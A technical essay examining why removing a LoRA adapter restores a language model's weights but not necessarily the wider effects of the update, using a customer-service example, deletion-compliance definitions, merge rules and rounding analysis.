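# Why detaching an isolated update may not undo its effects

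## Updates stored apart from the model, and the case that detaching them is enough

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. The weights determine what text the model produces from a given input. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the model on examples, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Most training happens before release, but developers also change models afterwards to teach them about a company's products or correct unwanted behavior. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

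Fine-tuning can either overwrite a model's weights or leave them alone and store the change in a small separate file, which the software adds in while the model runs. A change stored separately is easy to remove, since the model runs on its old weights again once the file is gone. But while the update was in use, people read the model's answers, engineers trained other components alongside it, and some of its output went into databases and later datasets. Removing the file changes none of this, so it can restore the weights without undoing the update's effects.

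### The low-rank adapter

Developers can update a trained model, called the base model, by freezing its weights and training a small set of extra weights. They store these extra weights, called an adapter, separately from the base model. The most widely used kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

Most of the work inside a language model consists of taking a list of numbers x, multiplying it by a large table of weights W, and passing on the result, h = Wx. LoRA adds a second term:

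h = Wx + BAx

Here A and B are two thin tables. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an example with a width of 4096 and a rank of 8, where the rank is the thin dimension A and B share. If W is 4096 by 4096, A has 8 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the 4096 incoming numbers to 8, B expands those 8 back to 4096, and the model adds the result to Wx.

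W holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. In general, an adapter of rank r needs r(n_in + n_out) numbers, against n_in × n_out for the full table. The small file can still have a large effect, because the product BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 table and can shift every entry of W at once. The low rank does limit the kind of shift, since the adapter responds to at most eight directions in the input and can push the output along at most eight.

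During training W stays fixed and only A and B change. B normally starts at zero, so BAx is zero for every input and a new adapter does nothing until training begins. Training also takes less memory, because the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) typically keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, and with LoRA it needs them only for A and B. A real model has many tables like W, and developers choose which of them get an adapter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, maintains PEFT, a widely used software library for adapters. In its *Troubleshooting*, the status report for one small model, FLAN-T5-small, lists 344,064 trainable adapter weights out of 60.9 million in total, about 0.6%. The saved file holds the adapter's weights and a short configuration, but not the base model.

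This is ordinary commercial practice. At least one large fine-tuning service uses LoRA, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. One copy of a base model can also serve many adapters at once. With vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, each request can specify an adapter, and vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes a server that handles those requests in parallel with requests to the base model.

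### Attached, merged and overwritten

Detaching an adapter means no longer applying it, which is possible only if its weights are still separate from the base weights.

While the adapter is attached, W and BA are stored separately in memory and the model computes both terms. Detaching it removes the BA term. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* includes options to disable the adapters temporarily, which keeps them in memory while the base model runs alone, and to delete an adapter. On a vLLM server that allows changes while it runs, a single web request naming an adapter removes it.

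Operators sometimes merge the adapter into the model instead, computing W′ = W + BA once and storing the sum in place of W, because handling the adapter separately can slow down each answer. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide offers two ways to merge. One discards A and B from memory after the addition, which leaves nothing to detach. The other keeps them so that the operator can subtract BA later, with small rounding errors in some settings. Somebody who has only W′ cannot recover W from it, because infinitely many pairs of a base and an adapter add up to the same W′.

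Direct fine-tuning overwrites the values in W instead of storing the update separately in A and B, so there is nothing to detach. Developers can restore the old weights exactly only if they saved a copy. Otherwise, they have to train the model towards its former behaviour and check how close it gets.

### Why detaching restores the model exactly

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) gives what is, on its own terms, a formal proof that detaching an update is enough to undo its effects. It divides the model's weights into a core, W, and a behavioural part, BA. Training the adapter changes only BA, and unloading the adapter removes BA. Since W never changed, the model then computes the same function as before the update. Konduru calls this recovery "exact by construction".

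Turning off every adapter also restores the original computation in a deep model. The first layer gets the same input as before the adapters were added and computes the same output, so the second layer gets its original input too, and so on through the last layer. While the adapters are on, a change in the first layer alters what the second receives, and forty layers later the effects are too mixed for anyone to trace, but removing the adapters doesn't require tracing them.

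I think this is where the case is at its most impressive.

The result holds regardless of how long the adapter trained, what data it trained on, or whether what it learned was harmful. It holds even for an adapter that someone poisoned on purpose. The operator doesn't retrain anything or estimate which weights to repair. A test can confirm the recovery, and in Konduru's experiments the outputs after unloading matched the base model's to within numerical precision, but the argument doesn't depend on the test.

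Konduru contrasts this with direct changes to the weights, which the paper calls structurally irreversible. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the definition excludes cases where someone kept a copy of the old weights. With a copy, direct fine-tuning can also be reversed exactly. An adapter makes going back much more convenient, since the intact copy is already running, many adapters can share it, and removing one takes a single command instead of reloading a whole model.

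Some settings in common software break the premise that nobody wrote to W, so it needs checking. Many layers add a fixed offset, called a bias, to their output, and one option trains the base model's biases along with the adapter. The configuration reference in Hugging Face's *LoRA* warns that the model then no longer gives the base model's output, even with the adapter disabled. Another option, OLoRA, alters the base weights before training to give the adapter a better starting point. Hugging Face's *Models* describes how to convert such an adapter into a standard one that needs no change to the base. Developers can also train a full layer, often the output layer, alongside the adapter, and they then have to restore the original layer when they remove the adapter. These exceptions don't count against the argument, because the bias option is off by default and an operator can compare the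 base weights with the original file, number by number.

### The rest of a deployed system

So the case holds for W and BA. Konduru's experiments stay close to that pair, and the paper explicitly leaves out several adapters working together and long runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A deployed assistant usually has more parts:

- Other adapters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, describe providers that run thousands of task-specific adapters on shared base models. They also show how closely an adapter fits the weights beneath it. They trained one on the model LLaMA3.1-8B, then trained the base further on four kinds of text in turn, from biomedical papers to news. With each changed base the old adapter scored lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than it had with the original, though still higher than the changed base with no adapter. An adapter that engineers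 trained on top of another adapter may well have the same problem when the lower one goes.
- A router, the component that decides which adapters process a given input. Engineers may have tuned it while the detached adapter was among the choices.
- Running statistics. Some normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, store averages of past activations and reuse them. These averages can move while an adapter trains, and by default PEFT doesn't save them in the adapter's file.
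- Caches. A server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, and those results depend on which adapter was on. The scheme in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* puts the adapter's ID into the label of each cached block, so that requests to the base model don't pick up the adapter's results. The price, as *Activated LoRA* points out, is that switching adapters in the middle of a conversation means recomputing the cache for all the earlier turns. Even then the words of those turns stay the same, including the replies that the model produced with the adapter on.
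- A memory store, where the assistant saves notes about users and looks them up in later conversations.
- Logs of past conversations. These are also the main evidence of what the adapter did, and an adapter's name alone may not identify it: vLLM lets operators load new weights under an existing name while the server keeps running, so a log that records only the name can mix several versions.
- Future training data, which developers may draw from those logs or from the public web.
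- The people and the other computer systems that received the outputs and acted on them.

Detaching BA does not by itself change any of these. A careful operator can deal with some of them fairly easily, as engineers already have with cache labels, but may have no control over the last two.

### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a frozen base model. On day 1, its engineers attach an adapter they trained on old support conversations to speed up refund cases. The adapter does this, but it also leads the assistant to tell customers that the shop refunds opened software, which its policy forbids. Nobody notices until the end of day 30, when the engineers detach the adapter. At 2,000 conversations a day, the assistant has by then had 60,000 with the adapter attached.

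On day 31, an engineer asks the model, without the update, a set of test questions with random sampling turned off and gets the same answers it gave before day 1. Detaching the update has restored the original weights, as promised.

On day 12, however, the engineers had trained a second adapter, for replies in German, with the refund adapter switched on. In the third week they tuned the router on live traffic. The memory store holds notes that several hundred customers may return opened software, and the assistant retrieves those notes whenever one of these customers writes in. Some of the customers have already received refunds. The 60,000 conversations are queued for the next round of fine-tuning. On day 20 a member of staff copied one of the assistant's answers onto the shop's public help page, where any company collecting text for training can find it.

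## Three meanings of undoing an update

Whether the shop has undone its refund update on day 31 depends on what counts as undoing it. There are at least three standards in the literature:

- Stored state. The operator picks a list of files, such as the base weights. Removal succeeds if every bit in those files is the same as before the update.
- Behaviour. A tester picks a set of inputs. Removal succeeds if the system responds to them as it did before the update, with the same answers or, more strictly, the same probabilities for every possible answer.
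- Never happened. Removal succeeds if the whole system, including what outsiders have seen of it, is as it would be now had nobody ever applied the update.

The stored-state and behavioural standards compare the system with its own past, while the never-happened standard compares it with what it would be now without the update. These standards can conflict. Suppose a customer gave the assistant a new delivery address on day 9, and the engineers later restore the memory store from a backup made before day 1. Every bit of the store is back to its earlier state, but the address is gone, and the store would still hold it if the refund adapter had never existed.

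Stored state is the easiest to check. An operator computes a checksum, a short number derived from all the bits of a file, before the update is attached and after it is detached. If the weights match, the model's behaviour matches too, provided the software and numerical precision are the same. Behaviour is harder to check because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, so a tester needs a way to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities.

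### The Recoverability Factor

Konduru measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For one input, with original probabilities p and new probabilities q over the possible outputs y,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

This is zero when p and q are the same and grows as q gives less weight to outputs that p favoured. Konduru averages it over a fixed set of prompts and then defines the Recoverability Factor:

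RF = 1 − KL(original, recovered) / KL(original, adapted)

Suppose a customer asks whether the shop takes back opened software, and the base model says "No" with probability 0.9 and "Yes" with probability 0.1. With the adapter on, each answer has probability 0.5, which gives a KL of 0.368. An imperfect rollback changes the probabilities to 0.8 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", with a KL of 0.037. RF is then 1 − 0.037/0.368, or about 0.90.

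RF can be negative, although Konduru states that it always lies between 0 and 1. If a botched rollback left the model at 0.3 for "No" and 0.7 for "Yes", the KL would be 0.794 and RF about −1.16. RF is undefined when the update makes no difference on the chosen prompts, because the formula then divides by zero.

Averaging can hide a failed repair. If an update shifts the answers to 1,000 test prompts by the same amount, and a rollback repairs 999 of them and leaves one untouched, RF is 0.999, even if the remaining prompt is the one about opened software. Konduru proposes scoring each prompt separately to catch such cases, which works if the prompt is in the test set.

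Other researchers use a looser behavioural test. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) presents SoLA, a method that ties each corrected fact to a key, so that deleting the key switches the correction off. Its rollback test compares predictions for each fact from the base model, the edited model, and the model after the key is deleted. The rollback counts as a success when the last prediction matches the first, while edits whose keys have not been deleted continue to work. A model could pass this test even if the probabilities it assigns differ slightly from the base model's, or if the edit's weights are still on disk.

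### What Konduru's experiments show

Konduru tested the 1.5-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. After the adapter was unloaded, the KL divergence from the original model was below 10⁻⁶, which Konduru treats as zero within numerical precision, so RF = 1. For comparison, Konduru also changed the core weights directly, at three intensities. The KL divergence afterwards ranged from 0.169 to 14.7 for the smaller model and from 0.355 to 15.6 for the larger one, and RF was 0 every time.

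That 0 follows from the set-up. Konduru kept no copy of the old weights in this arm, so the "recovered" model was still the adapted model. Konduru writes that the divergence after the reset equals the peak divergence, which makes the fraction in the formula 1 and RF 0. A saved checkpoint would have given RF = 1 here as well, and an adapter merged into the base by someone who kept no copy of W would score 0. The experiment therefore distinguishes having the old weights from not having them.

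For direct weight changes, Konduru also lists recoverability of 30% for the 1.5B model, 40% for the 3B model and 10% for a 7B model. The first two figures conflict with RF = 0 for the same models. The set-up mentions partial restoration and "reset heuristics", so the percentages may come from one of those.

The first results table has a different problem. It reports KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a symmetric relative of KL, as Konduru raises an "elimination rate", apparently the share of the adapter removed.

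| Elimination rate | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0116 | 0.00574 |
| 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.665 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 9.63 |
| 0.05 | 18.6 | 0.0076 |
| 0.2 | 0.0103 | 0.0767 |
| 0.4 | 0.00194 | 0.0435 |
| 0.6 and above | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ |

Konduru notes a few pages earlier that JS can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, so the 9.63 must be an error. The KL column is odd too. If a rate of 0 means that the whole adapter is still on, then removing 5% of it takes the model about 1,600 times as far from the original as removing none, which is an RF of about −1,600 by the formula. An early draft by Konduru has the same KL column and describes it as falling steadily. The divergence also vanishes with 40% of the adapter apparently still in place. The argument from frozen weights gives no reason to expect this, since it covers only full removal.

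Konduru tested one adapter at a time on fixed prompts, with no memory store and no later training on top of the adapter, so the measurements can't support claims that go beyond the proof.

### The never-happened standard, made exact

Cryptographers have precisely defined the never-happened standard for a related problem, the deletion of personal data. Laws in the European Union and California let people ask a company to erase what it holds about them, but don't spell out what erasure involves. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) proposes a definition with three parties. The collector X is the company and its computers. The requester Y sends X some data and later asks X to delete it. The environment Z is everybody else who deals with X, and it may be actively trying to expose X's failures.

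The definition compares two executions:

1. In the real execution, Y sends its data and then asks for deletion, while Z interacts with X throughout.
2. In the ideal execution, a silent party takes Y's place. It sends nothing and so has nothing to delete. Z can behave exactly as before.

At the end of each, one looks at the state of X, meaning the contents of its memory, together with the view of Z, which includes every message that Z exchanged with X. Both depend partly on chance, so Garg and colleagues compare probabilities. They imagine a distinguisher D, a procedure that receives the state and the view and outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which execution they came from. X complies if, for every Y, Z and D,

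| Pr[D = 1 in the real execution] − Pr[D = 1 in the ideal execution] | ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. If ε is exactly zero, the two executions are indistinguishable even in principle.

The condition on X's memory is much stricter than a condition on its behaviour alone. Garg and colleagues describe a database that "deletes" an entry by adding the word "deleted" to it. Every lookup can still return the right result, even though all the data remains in memory. Their remedy is a history-independent data structure, whose layout in memory depends only on its present contents, not on the operations that produced them.

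The condition on Z's view is even stricter. X may not reveal Y's data to anyone, because X can't delete what others have learnt. However, Garg and colleagues offer a conditional version for a collector that passes data to a partner, such as a storage provider, that also honours deletion requests.

This definition concerns personal data, but it applies fairly directly to updates. Y is the team that supplies the refund adapter on day 1 and withdraws it on day 30. X is the shop's assistant, with its weights, memory store and logs, and Z is the customers and the public web. In the real execution customers read that they can return opened software, and in the ideal one they read that they can't. Z's view therefore differs between the two executions from the first such answer on, and nothing the shop does later can remove the difference. By this definition, an operator can't fully undo any update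 that has noticeably changed what users see.

Under this definition, X couldn't even keep an incident report, since a note that the shop once removed a faulty adapter is a trace in X's memory. Garg and colleagues mention a milder variant in which the requester in the ideal execution sends the same kinds of messages with different contents. X could then remember that it had deleted something, but not what. Even that is probably too strict for a company that wants to learn from its mistakes.

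### The pseudonym example

A collector can also fail through no fault of its own. Garg and colleagues describe a collector X that gives each user a pseudonym, computed from the user's identity by a secret, reversible scrambling P. Suppose Anna registers and receives the pseudonym K7, then opens a second account under the name "K7". When she later asks X to delete the first account, X erases every record of it. But X still stores the name K7 for the second account, and running P backwards on K7 gives "Anna".

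X had no way to determine that the pseudonym on the second account came from its own output. To keep such cases out of the definition, Garg and colleagues forbid Y to send messages to Z, though Z may send messages to Y. They also require Y to request the deletion of everything it sent. If the second account belongs to Y, Y has to request its deletion. If it belongs to Z, Z must have got the pseudonym from Y, which the first rule forbids.

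A real shop can't impose that rule. A customer who read the wrong refund answer may paraphrase it in a complaint or a product review, and the shop will store that text like any other. The removed update's output then comes back under a name that the operator can't match to it, as K7 did.

### A weaker definition

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the 2020 definition mixes deletion with secrecy. Social networks and messaging apps automatically fail it because their users see each other's posts. Leaking a single bit is enough to fail, as they show with a collector X that tells each new user whether the number of current users is odd or even. X tells user Z "even" if user Y joined first, and "odd" if Y never existed. After Y leaves, X's memory is the same in both cases, but X still fails the definition because it told Z something different.

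Their alternative drops the ideal execution and considers only what X retains. X complies if a program called a simulator, given only the exchanges between Z and X, can produce a memory state that no distinguisher can tell from the real one. Anything X still holds about Y is then already revealed by Z's exchanges with X. Y may talk to Z freely. A public message board passes if it properly erases deleted posts, even though people who read a post before it was deleted still remember it.

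This seems much closer to what one can reasonably ask of an operator, but it's too lenient for updates. The shop rightly no longer has to answer for what its customers remember, but it could also keep the notes about opened software. Those notes come from conversations with customers, so a simulator with the transcripts could write the same ones. The shop could keep the 60,000 logged conversations for the same reason. It probably couldn't keep the German adapter or the tuned router, because the engineers trained them on internal results of the refund adapter, which no transcript contains. Godin and Lamontagne point out that, in the extreme, a collector could comply trivially by sending its entire memory to everyone it deals with. They set this case aside because they are modelling honest collectors.

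They also observe that any collector could meet the stricter definition by brute force: keeping snapshots of its state, restoring one from before Y's data arrived, and replaying everything since then that didn't come from Y. For a trained model, this amounts to retraining without the unwanted data, which is the usual standard for judging removal.

### Three hard cases

On day 31 the shop's base weights match their checksum, but the memory store contains notes that it wouldn't have without the update. The shop meets the stored-state standard only if the list of files leaves out the memory store. The behavioural result depends on how the tester asks the question about opened software. If the question goes straight to the bare model, the model gives its old answer and RF is 1. If it comes from a logged-in customer, the software adds the stored note to the prompt, and the answer may well be "Yes"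 although no weight has changed. Anyone who reports that a rollback passed either test therefore has to say what the test covered. The shop fails the never-happened standard in either case, because the notes are still there.

Two models can also have different weights and identical outputs. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input first by a and then by b. It returns the input unchanged when a = b = 1, and also when a = 2 and b = 0.5. These two versions behave identically on every input, but they can respond differently to further training. If the input is 1 and a training step lowers the output by subtracting 0.1 × b from a and 0.1 × a from b, the first model's output falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second's to 1.95 × 0.3 = 0.585. Engineers who "undo" an overwritten model by training it until its answers match the old ones can therefore get a perfect RF and still have a model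 that reacts to the next update differently from the original. If nobody will train the model again, matching behaviour is arguably enough.

Finally, suppose the shop restores the weights and returns the memory store, the logs and the help page to exactly the state they would have had without the update. But some customers have already received refunds for opened software and told their friends. Before day 1, one conversation in 100 was about returning opened software, and now three in 100 are. The model refuses each request with the same probability as before, so the shop sends out three times as many refusals. This doesn't affect RF, because Konduru holds the prompts fixed and only the prompts have changed. It does count under Garg and colleagues' definition, because the customers' messages are part of Z's view, but X no longer holds anything the shop could delete.

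## Interference between merged adapters

Turning off every adapter gives back the base model exactly. But an operator with several adapters running often wants to remove one and keep the rest, and what changes then depends on which others are still on. Researchers often call any drop in score after combining adapters "interference". A stricter definition compares the joint effect of two adapters with the sum of their separate effects. If f(0) is the base model's output, f(1) and f(2) are the outputs with one adapter on, and f(1,2) is the output with both, then

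interference = f(1,2) − f(1) − f(2) + f(0)

When this is zero, removing adapter 1 changes the output by the same amount whether or not adapter 2 is running.

### One weight and two adapters

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose the input and weight are both 1, adapter 1 changes the weight by −2, and adapter 2 changes it by +1.5.

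| Adapters on | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Adapter 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Adapter 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interference is 0.5 − 0 − 2.5 + 1 = −1. Removing adapter 1 raises the output by 2 when adapter 2 is on (from 0.5 to 2.5), but only by 1 when adapter 2 is off (from 0 to 1). The first change minus the second always equals the interference with its sign reversed.

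Interference arises here because the unit outputs zero instead of any negative value. Adapter 1 alone lowers the weight by 2, but the output falls by only 1 because it can't go below zero. With adapter 2 also on, the weight stays positive, so adapter 1 lowers the output by the full 2. Two consecutive layers can interfere even without this cut-off. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by 1, and each adapter raises one of those factors to 1.5. For an input of 1, adding the adapters' separate effects predicts an output of 2, but the actual output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A language model has dozens of layers, so some interference is almost certain, but its size is an open question.

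As long as the adapters are stored separately, switching off adapter 1 gives exactly f(2), even if the two interfere. But interference makes it impossible to predict that result from tests of adapter 1 on its own. Testing every combination instead soon takes a lot of computation, since ten adapters can run in 1,023 different combinations.

### What can still be separated after a merge

Merging makes an adapter harder to remove. If D1 and D2 are the full tables of changes from two adapters (each one a product BA), the simplest merge stores W + D1 + D2. As with a single adapter, an operator can subtract D1 later only if they have kept a copy of it.

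Some ways of combining adapters keep them separable. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which merges adapters for an image model, stacks their thin tables into one larger adapter. Its product exactly equals the weighted sum of the originals, and each original still occupies its own rows and columns, so an operator could remove one. Averaging the A tables and the B tables separately creates cross terms such as B₁A₂, which passes the input through the second adapter's A table and then the first adapter's B table. Neither original adapter contained these terms, so subtracting either one leaves them behind.

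Researchers have also developed merging rules meant to reduce the damage adapters do to each other. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, compare four of them with the plain sum:

- Task arithmetic multiplies each adapter's changes by a coefficient, here 0.5, before adding them.
- TIES discards each adapter's smallest changes. For every weight it then picks the sign with the larger total behind it and averages only the changes that have that sign.
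- MagMax keeps only the largest change to each weight.
- DARE discards a random share of each adapter's changes and scales up the rest to compensate.

Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and the operator later wants to remove the first one. The table compares subtracting that adapter's contribution with merging the other two from scratch, assuming TIES's trimming keeps all three changes.

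| Rule | Merged change | After subtraction | Merged from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Task arithmetic at 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| TIES | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| MagMax | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

Subtraction works for the two rules that only add and scale. With TIES and MagMax, the +0.5 displaced the other adapters' changes, and subtracting it doesn't restore them, so the removed adapter still affects the model.

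DARE, by contrast, randomly chooses which of an adapter's changes to drop without regard to the other adapters. The merge is therefore still a sum, but its terms differ from the changes saved in the adapter files. If DARE drops half the changes and doubles the rest, a saved change of +0.5 becomes either 0 or +1. To subtract the right amount later, the operator needs a record of which value was used.

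In all these cases, the operator can redo the merge without the unwanted adapter if the base, the other adapters and the exact settings are still available. Adapters are small, so keeping them takes little storage.

### Rounding

Even when an adapter was merged by plain addition, subtracting it may not restore the original weights, because computers store weights with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart, and values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1.0. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609, leaving the weight about 0.004 below its original value.

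A weight of exactly 1.0 is an unfavorable case because the spacing between representable numbers changes there. Starting from 1.5, the same two steps both round to 1.5. More generally, except for exact rounding ties, adding and then subtracting one adapter restores a weight if the weight and the merged value both lie strictly between the same two powers of two. This is probably true of most weights in a large model when the update is small.

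Subtracting an adapter is less reliable when several were merged together. If two adapters each raise a weight of 1.5 by 0.003, the sum of 1.506 rounds up to 1.5078. Subtracting one of them gives 1.5048, which rounds to 1.5078 again. Merging only the remaining adapter would have left the weight at 1.5, since 0.003 is too small to change it alone. The weight is therefore still a full rounding step too high, even though the removed adapter is no longer listed.

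Rounding can erase much of a small update when it is merged. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged a deliberately small update into Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-weight model from Nvidia. The median change was 1.5% of a rounding step in bfloat16, and only 2.6% of the weights in the adapted tables changed after rounding. By overall size (the square root of the summed squares of all changes), 34% of the update survived. When they merged the same adapter into Nvidia's compressed release of the model, which stores the adapted weights in 8 or 4 bits, 7% survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

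The change that survives rounding differs in direction from the trained update, so it isn't just a weaker copy. Sandha and colleagues compared the two directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and got 0.24 to 0.28 in bfloat16. Rounding keeps the changes that are large relative to the weight they are added to, and that relative size has little to do with how much a change matters for the task.

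This update was deliberately small, and larger ones are less likely to be lost, but other groups report similar losses. *Sol-H3* (2026) found that 86% to 94% of the nonzero changes in six weight tables of a video model rounded back to the original weight. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) merged an adapter into a 4-bit model and got an accuracy of 75.6, barely above the 74.0 without the adapter.

This leaves hardly anything to remove, but it also means that a merged model can behave differently from the same model with the adapter attached. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) checked this for 51 fine-tuned checkpoints under a rule set in advance: the merged and unmerged versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and three summary rates had to differ by no more than 0.02. Only 3 checkpoints passed, although most of the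 differences were small. If the online shop had merged its refund adapter, engineers who later loaded the adapter file to reconstruct the answers customers had read could get different answers.

All of these figures concern merging, and nobody seems to have published measurements of the error that remains after unmerging. Hugging Face documents its unmerge function as returning the base model but gives no error figure. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a thread on the company's forum, a user found that only about 10% of a model's final activations stayed identical after a merge. A reply called some loss of precision "inevitable" and said it was worse with stronger compression. How much error remains after unmerging matters in practice, because *dLoRA* (2024) describes a server that repeatedly merges and unmerges adapters while it handles requests. An operator can avoid the problem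 by reloading a saved copy of W, or detect it by comparing checksums.

At least one design makes the merge exact. Compressed formats often store each group of weights as small whole numbers plus a shared offset. *QA-LoRA* (2023) restricts the adapter so that merging changes only these offsets. Saving the old offsets should then be enough to reverse the merge, but engineers have to choose this design before training the adapter.

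### Four public adapters on one model

Aharon and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and merged four adapters that others had published for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. They tested the result on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

| Merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 |
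| Plain sum | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Task arithmetic at 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 |

The standard errors are about 0.013 for GSM8K and 0.039 for HumanEval, so the losses from the plain sum are well outside the noise.

By the strict definition, the GSM8K loss contains almost no interference, though Aharon and colleagues describe the result as substantial interference. On its own, the mathematics adapter lowers the GSM8K score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter lowers it by 5.3, while the medical adapter raises it by 1.6. The programming adapter lowered it by 2.2 as the first step of the merge. These effects add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and the four adapters together lower the score by 10.4. Each adapter has roughly the same effect in the merge as it does alone, so removing one should change the score by about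 as much as its separate test predicts. HumanEval may well be different. The programming adapter alone lowers that score by 3 points and the full merge lowers it by 18, but without separate scores for the other three adapters, nobody can tell how much of the difference is interference.

A second experiment, on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, provides all four scores the formula needs. The GSM8K score is 0.498 for the base model, 0.527 with a mathematics adapter, 0.365 with a general language adapter and 0.447 with both.

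0.447 − 0.527 − 0.365 + 0.498 = +0.053

With both adapters on, the score is 5.3 points higher than their separate effects predict. Removing the mathematics adapter lowers the score by 2.9 points when it is the only one on and by 8.2 points when the language adapter is on too. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 5.3-point difference is roughly twice its own standard error if the errors are independent. I'd treat it as suggestive.

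The largest effect in the study came from an adapter made for a different base model. Its public page listed it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3 as the base. Adding it to the other four adapters lowered the GSM8K score from 0.615 (in a rerun of the plain sum) to 0.381. A behavioural check on ten short prompts did not reveal the problem. The adapter's output differed from the base model's by a KL divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.42 for the legitimate mathematics adapter, so an operator relying on this check would have suspected the mathematics adapter instead.

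Anyone who picks adapters from search results can easily merge one with the wrong base model, and then has to find out which of several adapters is causing the problem. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 public adapters, 40 from searches for each of the two models, and checked whether each one named the right base and had a measurable effect on the weights. Six (7.5%) passed. The rest weren't necessarily broken, since many were made for an earlier version of the same model and presumably work with it. Eighteen of the 80 couldn't be loaded.

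### Reasoning traces that came back

Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, reports that combining two adapters changed the form of a model's answers. The base was a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which can write out its reasoning between special markers before it answers. Zou separately trained a knowledge adapter on 2 GB of medical text and a question-answering adapter on 50,000 medical questions with concise answers. The merged model used the knowledge adapter at a strength of 0.3 and the question-answering adapter at 0.7.

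With only the question-answering adapter, the model gave short, direct answers, but the mixed model tended to write out its reasoning first. Zou interprets this as the knowledge adapter reactivating or distorting a habit of the base model. As Zou moved the mix towards the knowledge adapter, BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with reference answers, fell from 17.84 to about 4.4, because the references contain no reasoning. But accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was higher with the knowledge adapter alone (69.29%) than with the question-answering adapter alone (66.38%).

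The mixed model also refused all ten test prompts about self-harm and dangerous acts, while the model with only the question-answering adapter refused none. Ten prompts are far too few to estimate a refusal rate, but if the effect is real, removing the knowledge adapter would also remove refusals that nobody had trained it to produce.

The evidence for interference in the strict sense is weaker than it looks. Zou generally lowered one adapter's strength while raising the other's, so the reasoning may have returned simply because the adapter that suppressed it had become weaker. This explanation fits a separate test of models Zou hadn't fine-tuned, in which the smaller Qwen3-8B showed signs of written-out reasoning in 98% to 99% of its answers to plain prompts. Zou also reports inconsistent BLEU scores, with 16.38 for the 0.3/0.7 merge in one place and about 4.4 for "mixed" models in another.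 Separating the two explanations would require testing the base model, each adapter alone at a fixed strength, and both adapters together at those same strengths.

Either explanation is a problem for an operator who wants to remove one adapter. If the question-answering adapter was suppressing a behavior of the base model, detaching it brings that behavior back, and testing the knowledge adapter in the merged model wouldn't have shown how strong the behavior is.

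### Scaling down, or never merging

Most of this damage may be avoidable. Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that halving each adapter's strength brings the GSM8K score back to within 0.2 points of the base model's. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) combines adapters without changing the base weights.

Halving the adapters' strength helps, but less than the GSM8K score alone would indicate, because HumanEval was still 6.7 points below the base model. The adapters also had little benefit to lose, since the mathematics adapter improved its own target benchmark by just 1 point, less than the standard error of 1.6. Reducing the strength further does not always help. At a strength of 0.3 the GSM8K score was 0.675, lower than at 0.5, although a strength of zero would give the base model's 0.707.

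Scaling also leaves a trace of a removed adapter in the strengths of the others. If Zou's knowledge adapter were withdrawn from the 0.3/0.7 mix, the other adapter would stay at 0.7, although it would presumably have run at full strength if the knowledge adapter had never been included. The same applies when engineers tune the strengths by testing. With all four adapters present, Aharon and colleagues searched for the combination that best preserved GSM8K performance and arrived at −0.5 for the mathematics adapter and 1 for the other three. Anyone who later removes one of those three should search again, because otherwise its influence remains in the mathematics adapter's strength, which a checksum of the weights would not cover.

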